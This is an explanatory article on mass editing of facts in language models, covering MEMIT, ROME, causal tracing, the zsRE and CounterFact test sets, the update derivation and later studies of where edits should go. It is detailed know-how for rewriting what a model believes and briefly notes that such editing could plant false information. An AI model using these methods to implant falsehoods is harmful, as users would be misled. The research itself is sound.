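# Mass editing of facts in language models and why the edits are hard to reverse

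## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model outputs about chosen facts without retraining it, usually by altering its weights directly. The first methods changed one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands in one operation. Unlike a database, a neural network has no built-in way to roll back a bad update. How fully one can reverse a mass edit depends first on what an edit is and how one tells that it worked.

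### Why edit a model at all

A language model learns facts from text collected before a certain date, so some facts are missing and others are wrong or out of date. On the project page for *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues give examples from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. It correctly placed the star Polaris in Ursa Minor, but it put Arneb in Aquila instead of Lepus and named Mike Pence as the current US vice president. A company might also want a model to include facts about its own products, which the public web hardly mentions.

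Retraining from scratch would fix all this, but it costs far too much to do just to change a single fact. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around 5 billion dollars on research and development compute in 2024, including about 500 million on the final training runs for the models it released, such as GPT-4.5.

Meng and colleagues warned that a malicious actor could use the same tool to plant false information. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, give this risk as one reason to want reversible edits. A more ordinary reason is that an update can seem correct at first and later turn out to be wrong.

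### Where a transformer keeps a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and passes the hidden states through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in many editing experiments, has 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

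Each layer adds two things to the hidden state *h*:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here *l* numbers the layer. The term *a* comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term *m* comes from the MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer), which works on each token separately. Since layers only ever add, the hidden state behaves like a running total that every layer reads from and writes to. Researchers call this total the residual stream. The MLP part has two weight matrices:

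$$m^{l} = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,\gamma(h^{l-1}))$$

The function γ rescales the hidden state, and σ is a nonlinear function that lets some numbers through and suppresses others. MEMIT changes only the second matrix, W_out.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. They proposed that each row of an MLP layer's first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and that the matching row of the second matrix is a value that makes certain next words more likely. To test this, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key, such as passages that end in a time range or passages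 about television shows.

The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower layers, the two almost never matched. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates hundreds of these memories in each layer, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differs from the top prediction of every individual memory in it. So a fact is not stored in a single row that an editor could overwrite.

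Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took a coarser view that later editing methods adopted. They treated the key as the whole vector that enters W_out when the model processes the last token of the subject's name ("Jordan" in "Michael Jordan"). The value is the vector that W_out returns, which encodes what the model has stored about that subject. Editing a fact then means changing W_out so that the same key returns a different value. They supported this view with an experiment in which they garbled the subject's name and restored parts of the computation one at a time. Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the network at the last subject token did much to bring back the right answer.

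This shows that the middle MLP layers matter in recall, but not that a new fact has to go there. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained different parts of three models separately on 1,000 new facts, and nearly any module in any layer could learn them.

### What counts as a good edit

Researchers who study editing represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball). A prompt contains the first two, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model supplies the third. Triples have a direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" are separate facts for editing methods, and changing both takes two edits. A batch of edits also cannot contain contradictions, such as changing Jordan's sport to both baseball and soccer.

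Suppose someone edits the model to change Jordan's sport from basketball (the original object) to baseball (the edited object). The edit has *efficacy* if the model now assigns a higher probability to baseball than to basketball on the prompt above. It has *generalisation* if the same holds for rewordings such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" It has *specificity* if the model still gives basketball as the sport of other players, such as Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson. It preserves *fluency* if the text the model generates afterwards does not degenerate into repetition, such as "baseball baseball baseball". Researchers usually measure fluency by the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which drops when text repeats itself.

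Efficacy has a lenient and a strict form. The lenient form requires only that the model give the edited object a higher probability than the original one, so an edit from basketball to baseball passes if baseball gets 3% and basketball 2%, even when golf gets 20%. The strict form requires the edited object to be the model's top answer. Scores from the two forms are not comparable.

Papers often combine the first three measures into one editing score, their harmonic mean, which a single bad result lowers more than it would an ordinary average. As a baseline for MEMIT, Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J by plain fine-tuning. Efficacy was 99.4%, generalisation 77.0% and specificity 46.9%, which gives an average of 74.4 and a harmonic mean of 67.6. Neither figure includes fluency, which had fallen from 622 to 294, meaning that the edited model was writing badly broken text. Specificity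 should be compared with the unedited GPT-J's score of 83.5%, not with 100%.

All four measures stay close to the edited fact. For damage further away, researchers turn to two general quantities.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. To calculate it, researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, flip the sign and apply the exponential function. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives 1/2 to half of the tokens and 1/8 to the other half also has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and Caddeo and colleagues, following earlier work, count a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse.

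Perplexity depends only on the token that did come next. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole probability distributions, for instance a model's predictions before an edit (P) and after it (Q):

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the model split its prediction evenly between two words before the edit and 90 to 10 afterwards, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping P and Q gives 0.37, so the order matters. ROME, the single-fact method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, uses KL divergence as a penalty while it searches for the new value. It penalises any shift in how the model continues "Michael Jordan is a", so that changing his sport does not also change the model's predictions about what kind of thing he is.

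### The two standard test sets

The older set, zsRE (for zero-shot relation extraction), began as a reading test. For *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers turn 120 relations into 1,192 question templates. For example, "educated at" became "Where did x graduate from?" and "What is x's alma mater?" Editing researchers later reused the questions because they already had rewordings. One typical record has the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, a rephrased question, and an unrelated question about the end of a strike in Australia. The facts are true, so zsRE tests whether an editing method can add correct information.

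zsRE measures specificity poorly because it looks for damage with a random unrelated question. An edit to a fact about a Swiss tank is more likely to disturb facts about other tanks. Meng, Bau and colleagues saw this with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning lowered specificity only from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE, but the same kind of fine-tuning lowered it from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact, their own test set.

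CounterFact has 21,919 records, and each one requests a false fact. Meng and colleagues took true triples from the public database Wikidata and replaced the object with another of the same sort. Falsehoods make a harder test, because the model starts out giving them a low probability and cannot pass by having half-known the answer already. Caddeo and colleagues print a record about the French actress Danielle Darrieux:

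| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Edit prompt | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" |
| Original object | French |
| Edited object | English |
| Paraphrase prompts (2) | An unrelated sentence, then "Danielle Darrieux, a native"; another, then "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" |
| Neighbourhood prompts (10) | Among them "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is" and "Maurice Genevoix, speaker of" |

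The neighbourhood prompts cover eight other people, including Montesquieu, Michel Rocard and François Bayrou (who appears three times), and the true answer for all of them is also French. Meng and colleagues queried Wikidata for subjects that share the edited fact's true object. They reasoned that such subjects lie close to Darrieux in the model's internal space and will be affected first if an edit spreads. The specificity score therefore measures whether English spills over onto other French speakers, but not whether it spills over onto speakers of Italian or Polish. Any change that makes French more likely in general also raises the score, even if the change is unwanted.

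CounterFact lists the true answer as the "original object", but that is not always the answer the unedited model gave. In 15.2% of the cases that Meng and colleagues tested, the unedited GPT-J already preferred the false object to the true one. For those records, restoring the true answer would not restore the model's original behavior.

### Three ways to supply a new fact

The usual way to teach a model a new fact is fine-tuning, which repeatedly runs the model on examples of the fact, measures the probability it assigns to the right answer, and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights so that this probability rises. Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning's poor reputation among editing researchers comes from bad procedure. Earlier studies trained each fact to completion before moving on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues instead cycled through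 all the facts repeatedly. With 1,000 zsRE facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, efficacy rose from 75.3% to 99.7% for one fine-tuning method and from 3.8% to 90.5% for another.

Direct editing calculates the weight change with a formula instead of adjusting the weights gradually. It finds the key that the subject produces and the value that would yield the new object, then computes the change that links them. ROME does this for one fact. MEMIT solves for many facts together by least squares and spreads the change over several layers. Meng and colleagues describe "explicitly calculated parameter updates" and use fine-tuning only as a rival to compare against, so it is wrong to call MEMIT mass fine-tuning, as people sometimes do. The confusion may come from MEMIT's use of gradient descent to find the hidden state that would produce the new answer, but it does not use gradient descent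 on the weights. Some other editors fall between direct editing and fine-tuning. MEND, for example, trains a second network whose output is the weight change.

The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and supply the fact from outside, either in the prompt or from a store that the system searches for each question. Facts supplied this way are easy to remove. *Balancing Knowledge Updates (2025)* lists the drawbacks: the answer depends on the quality of the retrieval, harmful text can get in, and the supplied fact may conflict with the one in the weights.

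Storing facts outside the model can perform better than editing them directly. *WikiBigEdit (2025)* tested models on a large stream of factual updates. Retrieval did far better than ROME, MEMIT and two other editors, though it used more computation per answer. Simple continued fine-tuning also beat the editors, with the same amount of computation per answer. However, direct editing is least suited to a stream of updates. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that editing all the facts in one batch still worked at 10,000 edits, while MEMIT failed after about 2,000 when the edits were made one after another.

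A direct edit adds one matrix, the update matrix Δ, to another. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first. If the 4 were a 5, the rank would be 2. Multiplying an input by a rank-one matrix gives one fixed output vector, scaled by how much of one particular direction the input contains. This is enough for ROME to attach a new value to one subject. In GPT-J, W_out has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 67 million numbers, but a rank-one change to it can be written with 20,480. A change that stores 1,000 facts at once has a rank of at most 1,000.

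*Singular value decomposition* splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them by strength. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has singular values 5 and 0, so one piece is the whole matrix. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5) has singular values of about 5.83 and 0.17. Dropping its weaker piece changes the output by at most 0.17 for any input of length 1. This is why a few strong pieces can often approximate a large matrix.

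## How MEMIT writes thousands of facts at once

MEMIT keeps most of the machinery of ROME, its single-fact predecessor. Both methods begin by asking which layers to change.

### Causal tracing

To answer that for ROME, Meng and colleagues used their garbled-name experiment, called causal tracing, which measures how much each hidden state contributes to recalling a fact. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The clean run is an ordinary one, and the model predicts Seattle. In the corrupted run they garble the subject's name by adding random noise to its tokens. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, saw the probability of Seattle fall from 92.3% to 0.1% when they did this. The third run keeps the noise but puts back one hidden state from the clean run. The resulting gain in the right answer's probability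 is that state's indirect effect:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states near the top of the network at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model predicts its answer from those states. The early effect at the subject's last token was the new finding. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

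One layer's MLP output is too small to make much difference alone, so the usual tracing procedure restores about ten neighbouring layers at a time. *But is it really in Rome*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that such a trace therefore points to a stretch of consecutive MLP layers, not a single one. ROME nevertheless edits a single layer, whereas MEMIT edits several consecutive layers.

### ROME, and why repeating it fails

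ROME needs a key and a value. For the key, Meng and colleagues run the subject's name through the model after various snippets of random text and average the vectors that enter W_out. For the value, they use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model predict the new object. The formula for the weight change is then

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k}, \qquad r = v - Wk$$

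Here *k* is the key, *v* is the new value, and *r* is the difference between *v* and the value the weight matrix returns now. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions the layer's ordinary keys use. Of all the changes that make the weight matrix return exactly *v* for this key, this one disturbs the outputs for ordinary keys least, measured by squared error.

ROME works very well for single facts. Meng and colleagues tested it on 2,000 CounterFact records in GPT-J, editing each separately, and measured 99.9% efficacy, 99.1% generalisation and 78.9% specificity, compared with 83.0% specificity before editing. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit. Fifteen volunteers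 also compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

Running ROME 10,000 times to edit 10,000 facts can damage earlier edits, because each run guarantees only its own fact. Suppose keys have two numbers instead of 16,384, and *C* is the identity matrix. A first edit gives the key (2, 0) the value we want. A second edit needs to change the value for the key (1, 1) by *s*. The formula gives Δ = *s*(0.5, 0.5), which adds *s* to the value for (1, 1) but also to the value for (2, 0), so the first edit is now off by *s*. Real keys can overlap far less because they have many more numbers, but small overlaps add up over thousands of edits.

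Meng and colleagues found in their MEMIT experiments that sequential ROME did well up to 10 facts but was already degrading at 32. Some of that degradation was avoidable, because r-ROME, the corrected version used in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024), does not suffer the model collapse seen with the original code. However, the guarantee still covers only one fact at a time.

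### The MEMIT procedure

A request to MEMIT contains a prompt with a gap for the subject, the subject, and the new object. In the example Meng and colleagues supply with their code, these are "plays the sport of", Michael Jordan and baseball. The request does not include the old object, basketball. A saved list of requests therefore records the intended new facts but not the model's previous answers.

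To choose which layers of GPT-J to edit, Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts that the model already got right. They restored hidden states at the subject's last token, first normally and then with the MLP layers at that token frozen in their corrupted state. If freezing the MLPs removes most of the benefit of restoring a state, recall must depend heavily on the MLPs above it. The gap between the two measurements was wide in the early-to-middle layers and shrank after layer 8. Freezing attention instead made little difference. They therefore chose layers 3 to 8, counting from 0.

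*Finding the target hidden state.* For each fact, MEMIT looks for a vector δ to add to the hidden state *h* at the subject's last token, after layer 8:

$$z_i = h_i + \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log P\big(o_i \mid x_j + p_i;\; h_i \to h_i+\delta\big)$$

The *o* is the new object, *p* is the prompt, and the *x*'s are random prefixes that help the edit work in different contexts. Minimising the negative logarithm maximises the probability of the new object. The search takes 25 steps of gradient descent and caps the length of δ at three quarters of the length of *h*. During the search, the model runs with *z* substituted for *h* and its weights unchanged. The resulting *z* is the target for the edited layers. If they can produce *z* whenever the model processes "Michael Jordan", the later layers will turn it into "baseball". ROME instead optimises the output of the one MLP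 layer it edits.

The searches are independent, so they could run in parallel. The original code ran them one after another, and for 10,000 facts on GPT-J they took 6.5 of the 7.4 hours. ROME took 12.3 hours.

*Spreading the change.* MEMIT now works upwards from layer 3. At each layer *l* it asks for an equal share of whatever is still missing at the final edited layer, *L* = 8:

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i}{L - l + 1}$$

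So layer 3 should close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Because changing one layer alters what the later layers receive, MEMIT runs the model again after each change to recompute the keys and remeasure *h*.

This order allows later layers to make up for earlier shortfalls. Suppose each layer achieves only 80% of its intended change, and each contribution passes up the residual stream unchanged. Layer 3 then closes 13% of the original gap instead of 17%, which leaves slightly more for the later layers to close. After layer 8, about 5% of the gap remains, compared with 20% if a single layer made the whole change with the same shortfall.

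*Changing each matrix.* At every layer, MEMIT has a key for each fact and the change in output that the key should produce. It must find one update matrix that produces the intended change for every key.

### Deriving the update matrix

Meng and colleagues treat the original matrix W₀ as if pretraining had fitted it by least squares. On this view, W₀ is the matrix that makes the total squared error between its outputs and the stored values as small as possible. Put the old keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K₀ and the old values as the columns of M₀. At the minimum the derivative of the error is zero, which gives the so-called normal equation:

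$$W_0 K_0 K_0^T = M_0 K_0^T$$

Now add new keys K with desired values M, and look for the matrix W₀ + Δ that fits the old and new pairs together. It satisfies a normal equation of the same form:

$$(W_0 + \Delta)(K_0K_0^T + KK^T) = M_0K_0^T + MK^T$$

Subtract the first equation from the second. The terms with M₀ cancel, leaving

$$\Delta\,(K_0K_0^T + KK^T) = (M - W_0K)K^T$$

Writing C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ and R for M − W₀K, and multiplying both sides by the inverse, we get the MEMIT update:

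$$\Delta = R K^T (C_0 + K K^T)^{-1}$$

For a batch of 1,000 facts in GPT-J, the parts are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Rows × columns |
|---|---|---|
| K | One column per new fact: the key its subject produces | 16,384 × 1,000 |
| R | One column per new fact: the change in output that this layer should make | 4,096 × 1,000 |
| KKᵀ | The directions that the new keys use | 16,384 × 16,384 |
| C₀ | The directions that old keys use, and how heavily to protect them | 16,384 × 16,384 |
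| Δ | The change to add to the weights | 4,096 × 16,384 |

Nobody has a list of the keys and values that a model learned in pretraining. The values no longer matter, because M₀ has cancelled. The keys appear only through C₀, which Meng and colleagues estimate by feeding the model Wikipedia text and collecting 100,000 of the vectors that enter the matrix:

$$C_0 = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

The expectation is the average of *kk*ᵀ over the sample, and λ sets how much weight the old knowledge gets. MEMIT uses λ = 15,000 for GPT-J. If the layer held *n* old keys, K₀K₀ᵀ would be *n* times the average of *kk*ᵀ, so this setting protects old knowledge as though it consisted of 15,000 typical keys. Raising λ increased specificity and fluency but reduced efficacy and generalisation. The combined editing score peaked at λ ≈ 10,000.

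The formula does not depend on the assumption that W₀ is a least-squares optimum. That assumption seems doubtful, because pretraining minimises the whole network's error in predicting the next token, and nothing forces any single matrix to minimise a squared error of its own. Gupta and colleagues instead define the goal as keeping the outputs for old keys at their current values. M₀ is then W₀K₀ by definition, so the first normal equation holds automatically and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The method does need Wikipedia text to represent the keys worth protecting.

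### A worked example

Take keys with two numbers again, let C₀ be the identity matrix, and edit one fact with key *k* = (2, 0). Let *r* be the change we want in its value. Then

$$C_0 + kk^T = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse has 0.2 and 1 on its diagonal, so the update is Δ = *r*(0.4, 0). To see how it affects any key, multiply (0.4, 0) by that key:

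| Key | Share of *r* it receives |
|---|---|
| (2, 0), the edited fact | 80% |
| (1, 1), an unedited fact | 40% |
| (0, 1), an unedited fact | 0% |

The edited fact falls short of its target because the formula balances the edit against preserving old knowledge. The fact at (1, 1) also changes, although it was not a target of the edit, because its key partly points in the same direction as the edited key. The fact at (0, 1) does not change because its key is at right angles to the edited key. ROME would use Δ = *r*(0.5, 0), giving the edited fact 100% of the intended change and the fact at (1, 1) 50% of it.

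If we protect old knowledge four times as strongly, by setting C₀ to four times the identity, the edited fact receives 50% and (1, 1) receives 25%. Both shrink in the same proportion because, for a single fact, λ changes only the strength of the edit. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches ROME's.

A more realistic C₀ also changes the direction of the update. Suppose we edit the key (1, 1), and ordinary text uses the first direction much more than the second, so that C₀ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The update becomes roughly *r*(0.05, 0.47). The key (1, 0) receives 5% of the change, compared with 33% under the identity matrix, and the key (0, 1) receives 47%. MEMIT therefore shifts side effects towards inputs that seldom occur in its Wikipedia sample. AlphaEdit, a later method, goes further and confines the change to directions that preserved knowledge does not use.

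Unlike ROME, MEMIT can edit (2, 0) and (1, 1) together. We request changes *r* and *s* for them, with C₀ set back to the identity. The first fact receives 73% of *r* and 18% of *s*, and the second receives 55% of *s* and 18% of *r*. When we ran ROME twice, the first fact received all of the second edit's change. Solving for both facts at once cuts this spillover to 18% but leaves both edits incomplete.

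### The 2022 results

Meng and colleagues compared MEMIT with sequential ROME, fine-tuning and MEND. MEND uses a second network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. To make many edits, it adds up their gradients and passes the total through that network. MEND made 10,000 edits in 98 seconds, while fine-tuning took 29 minutes.

The table shows the results for 10,000 edits to GPT-J. All scores except fluency are percentages. The zsRE scores use the strict test, and the CounterFact scores use the lenient one.

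| Method | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrase | zsRE specificity | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact specificity | CounterFact fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| Sequential ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
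| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

ROME's zsRE specificity of 0.9% means that the edited model could answer almost no unrelated questions, including those it could answer before. Its three main scores on CounterFact are all near 50%, which is what choosing at random between the old object and the new one would produce. MEND's specificity on CounterFact is high because its edits left the model almost unchanged.

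MEMIT was clearly the best of these methods, but it lowered CounterFact specificity by almost 10 points. The fine-tuning baseline was modest, adjusting only layer 21 for at most 25 steps, so its scores are weak evidence of what careful fine-tuning could do.

Meng and colleagues measured how performance changed as the number of edits rose from 1 to 10,000. MEND worked for one fact, declined quickly by six, and had lost all efficacy before 1,000. For small batches, ROME generalised better than MEMIT, with slightly lower specificity. The researchers attributed this to ROME's requirement that each new value be matched exactly. MEMIT's advantage appeared as the batches grew.

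MEMIT also worked on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, after Meng and colleagues moved the edits to layers 6 to 10 and raised λ to 20,000. With 10,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 97.2% and generalisation 82.2%. Specificity dropped from 81.6% to 70.8%, and fluency from 620 to 606.

Some relations were harder to edit than others. Meng and colleagues took 27 relations with at least 300 records each and edited 300 facts for each relation. Every method struggled to change which sport an athlete plays. For that relation, and for which company owns a product, MEMIT had to trade generalisation against specificity. Mixing two relations in one batch, in tests of up to 700 facts, neither helped nor hurt, as the score was close to the average of the two relations edited separately.

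In two tests with more practical updates, MEMIT taught GPT-J the results of the November 2022 US elections with 100% efficacy and 94% generalisation, and raised its accuracy on the constellations of 289 stars from 53% to 86%.

Later methods have improved on these scores only slightly. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced JEEP, which edits high layers as well as low ones. On the same test of 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, JEEP has an overall score of 86.5, against MEMIT's 85.8. MALMEN, a successor to MEND built for large batches, fixed MEND's failure to make edits take effect, reaching 98.2% efficacy, but its generalisation was only 46.0%.

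### ROME and MEMIT as one problem

ROME and MEMIT look like different algorithms, but Gupta and colleagues showed that both pursue the same two goals. One is preservation: the outputs for old keys should change as little as possible. The other is memorisation: the new keys should return their new values. ROME treats memorisation as a strict condition and minimises the damage to preservation subject to it. MEMIT adds the two errors together and minimises the total:

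$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lambda\,\|\hat W K_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K - V\|^2$$

The first term measures damage to old outputs, and the second measures how far the outputs for the new facts are from their targets V. (Here λ is written outside K₀, whereas Meng and colleagues include it in C₀.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the MEMIT update.

This raises the question of whether ROME's strict condition is what prevents mass editing. It is not. Gupta and colleagues derived a batch version of ROME, called EMMET, which requires every new key to return its value exactly:

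$$\Delta = R\,(K^TC_0^{-1}K)^{-1}K^TC_0^{-1}$$

With one fact, this reduces to the ROME formula. With many, the matrix in the brackets can be almost impossible to invert accurately, such as when two subjects have very similar keys. Gupta and colleagues therefore add 0.1 to each diagonal entry, which loosens the strict condition slightly. With this change, EMMET handles batches of up to 10,000 facts about as well as MEMIT. The main difference between editing one fact and editing thousands is that the editor solves for all of them together.

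MEMIT's other innovation, spreading the change over several layers, is a separate step that one can add to or remove from either ROME or MEMIT. When Gupta and colleagues restricted both methods to one layer and edited single facts, the scores were almost the same. Both reached 92.3 on GPT-J, while on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, ROME scored 91.7 and MEMIT 90.9. For batches, single-layer MEMIT still worked with up to 4,096 facts on GPT-J, 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and only 256 on Llama 2. Beyond those sizes, spreading the edits helped the two GPT models but not Llama 2. They remark that GPT-J is unusually easy to edit, which matters because many of the headline results come from it.

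### Does tracing find the right layers?

Causal tracing seems a straightforward way to choose layers, since it is meant to find where the model keeps a fact so that the fact can be changed there. Meng and colleagues supported this approach by trying other locations. Edits to late MLP layers, where tracing had found little effect, and edits to attention both did considerably worse than edits to the layers tracing had picked out.

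Hase and colleagues objected that these comparisons average over many facts. If tracing locates a fact, a fact with a strong trace at a given layer should be easier to edit there than one with a weak trace. They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, using ROME at different layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new object's probability that it achieved. At ROME's usual layer, the score's correlation with trace strength was −0.13, so strongly traced facts were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

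Hase and colleagues had little variation to explain, because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. But they reached the same conclusion when they scored edits by paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they switched to zsRE or GPT-2 XL. They also tried tasks that should suit causal tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most with a task they call fact forcing, in which the editor trains the model to give the true answer even when noise hides the subject. Although this task copies the set-up of causal tracing, the trace explained only about 3% more of the variation.

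The two sets of results are consistent if the best layer to edit depends mostly on the model and hardly at all on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) found this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They edited each fact at every layer to find its best layer, then compared this with using one fixed layer for all facts. On CounterFact, the best fixed layer achieved 98.7% efficacy in GPT-2 XL and at least 99.9% in Llama 2 and Gemma 3, compared with 100% for the best layer per fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where GPT-2 XL reached 82.6% with the fixed layer and 89.0% with the best layer per fact.

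Tracing can still help pick the fixed layer, but it is not the best tool. On WikiBio, the layer it chose for GPT-2 XL gave only 68.9%. Datta and colleagues propose comparing the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer. This usually chose a better layer than tracing and took less computing time, although tracing did beat a random choice. Their tests used methods that edit one layer at a time, so they do not directly show which range of layers is best for MEMIT.

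Some researchers now choose which layers to edit by testing the candidates. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and edited 500 facts at once. Early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token again worked best, but the best range only partly overlapped with the one that tracing highlighted, so they selected layers by measured editing performance. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses tracing, applying it to general rules in GPT-J. Formulas and descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and particular instances of it in layers 13 to 15, so the method edits the two groups of layers separately.

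Another response is that researchers have been tracing the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues point out that causal tracing follows the original answer, whereas an editor wants to promote a new one. They tracked both answers as 10,000 prompts passed through LLaMA-7B. Support for the original answer rose in the low layers at the subject's last token and again in the high layers at the end of the prompt. Support for the new answer rose little at the first point and fell at the second. JEEP therefore edits both places. With 10,000 CounterFact edits, editing both gave a score of 85.9, compared with 84.1 for the low layers alone and 66.3 for the high layers alone. These scores give the argument some support, but most of the benefit comes from the low layers, which MEMIT already edits.

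Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, give the strongest reason not to abandon localisation. They agree with Hase and colleagues about methods, such as causal tracing, that look only at effects on the final answer. Fine-tuning the parts these methods selected was often no better than fine-tuning the entire model. They had more success with the layers that first add the fact to the hidden state. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these were the layers where a simple classifier reading the hidden states rapidly got better at identifying the sport.

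Guo and colleagues then changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models by fine-tuning only the fact-lookup layers. These edits carried over to multiple-choice questions far better than edits at other locations. To test how easily the old facts came back, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers. The experiments used fine-tuning on small batches, not MEMIT, so it remains open whether MEMIT would gain as much from a better choice of layers. But the results suggest that location can affect how durable an edit is even when it hardly affects whether the edit works on its own prompt.

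A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case where editing seemed to confirm a location that was clearly wrong. Hase and colleagues traced many facts in GPT-J to layers below or well above those MEMIT changes, yet editing MEMIT's layers still changed the answers. They suggest that a change at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. If so, MEMIT can make a model answer "baseball" without removing whatever used to make it answer "basketball".

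## How an edit affects other facts

If someone edits a model to give a basketball player a new team, the player's league and home city may also have to change, but his nationality should stay the same. An edit can therefore fail either by changing facts that should have stayed the same or by not changing facts that should have changed with it.

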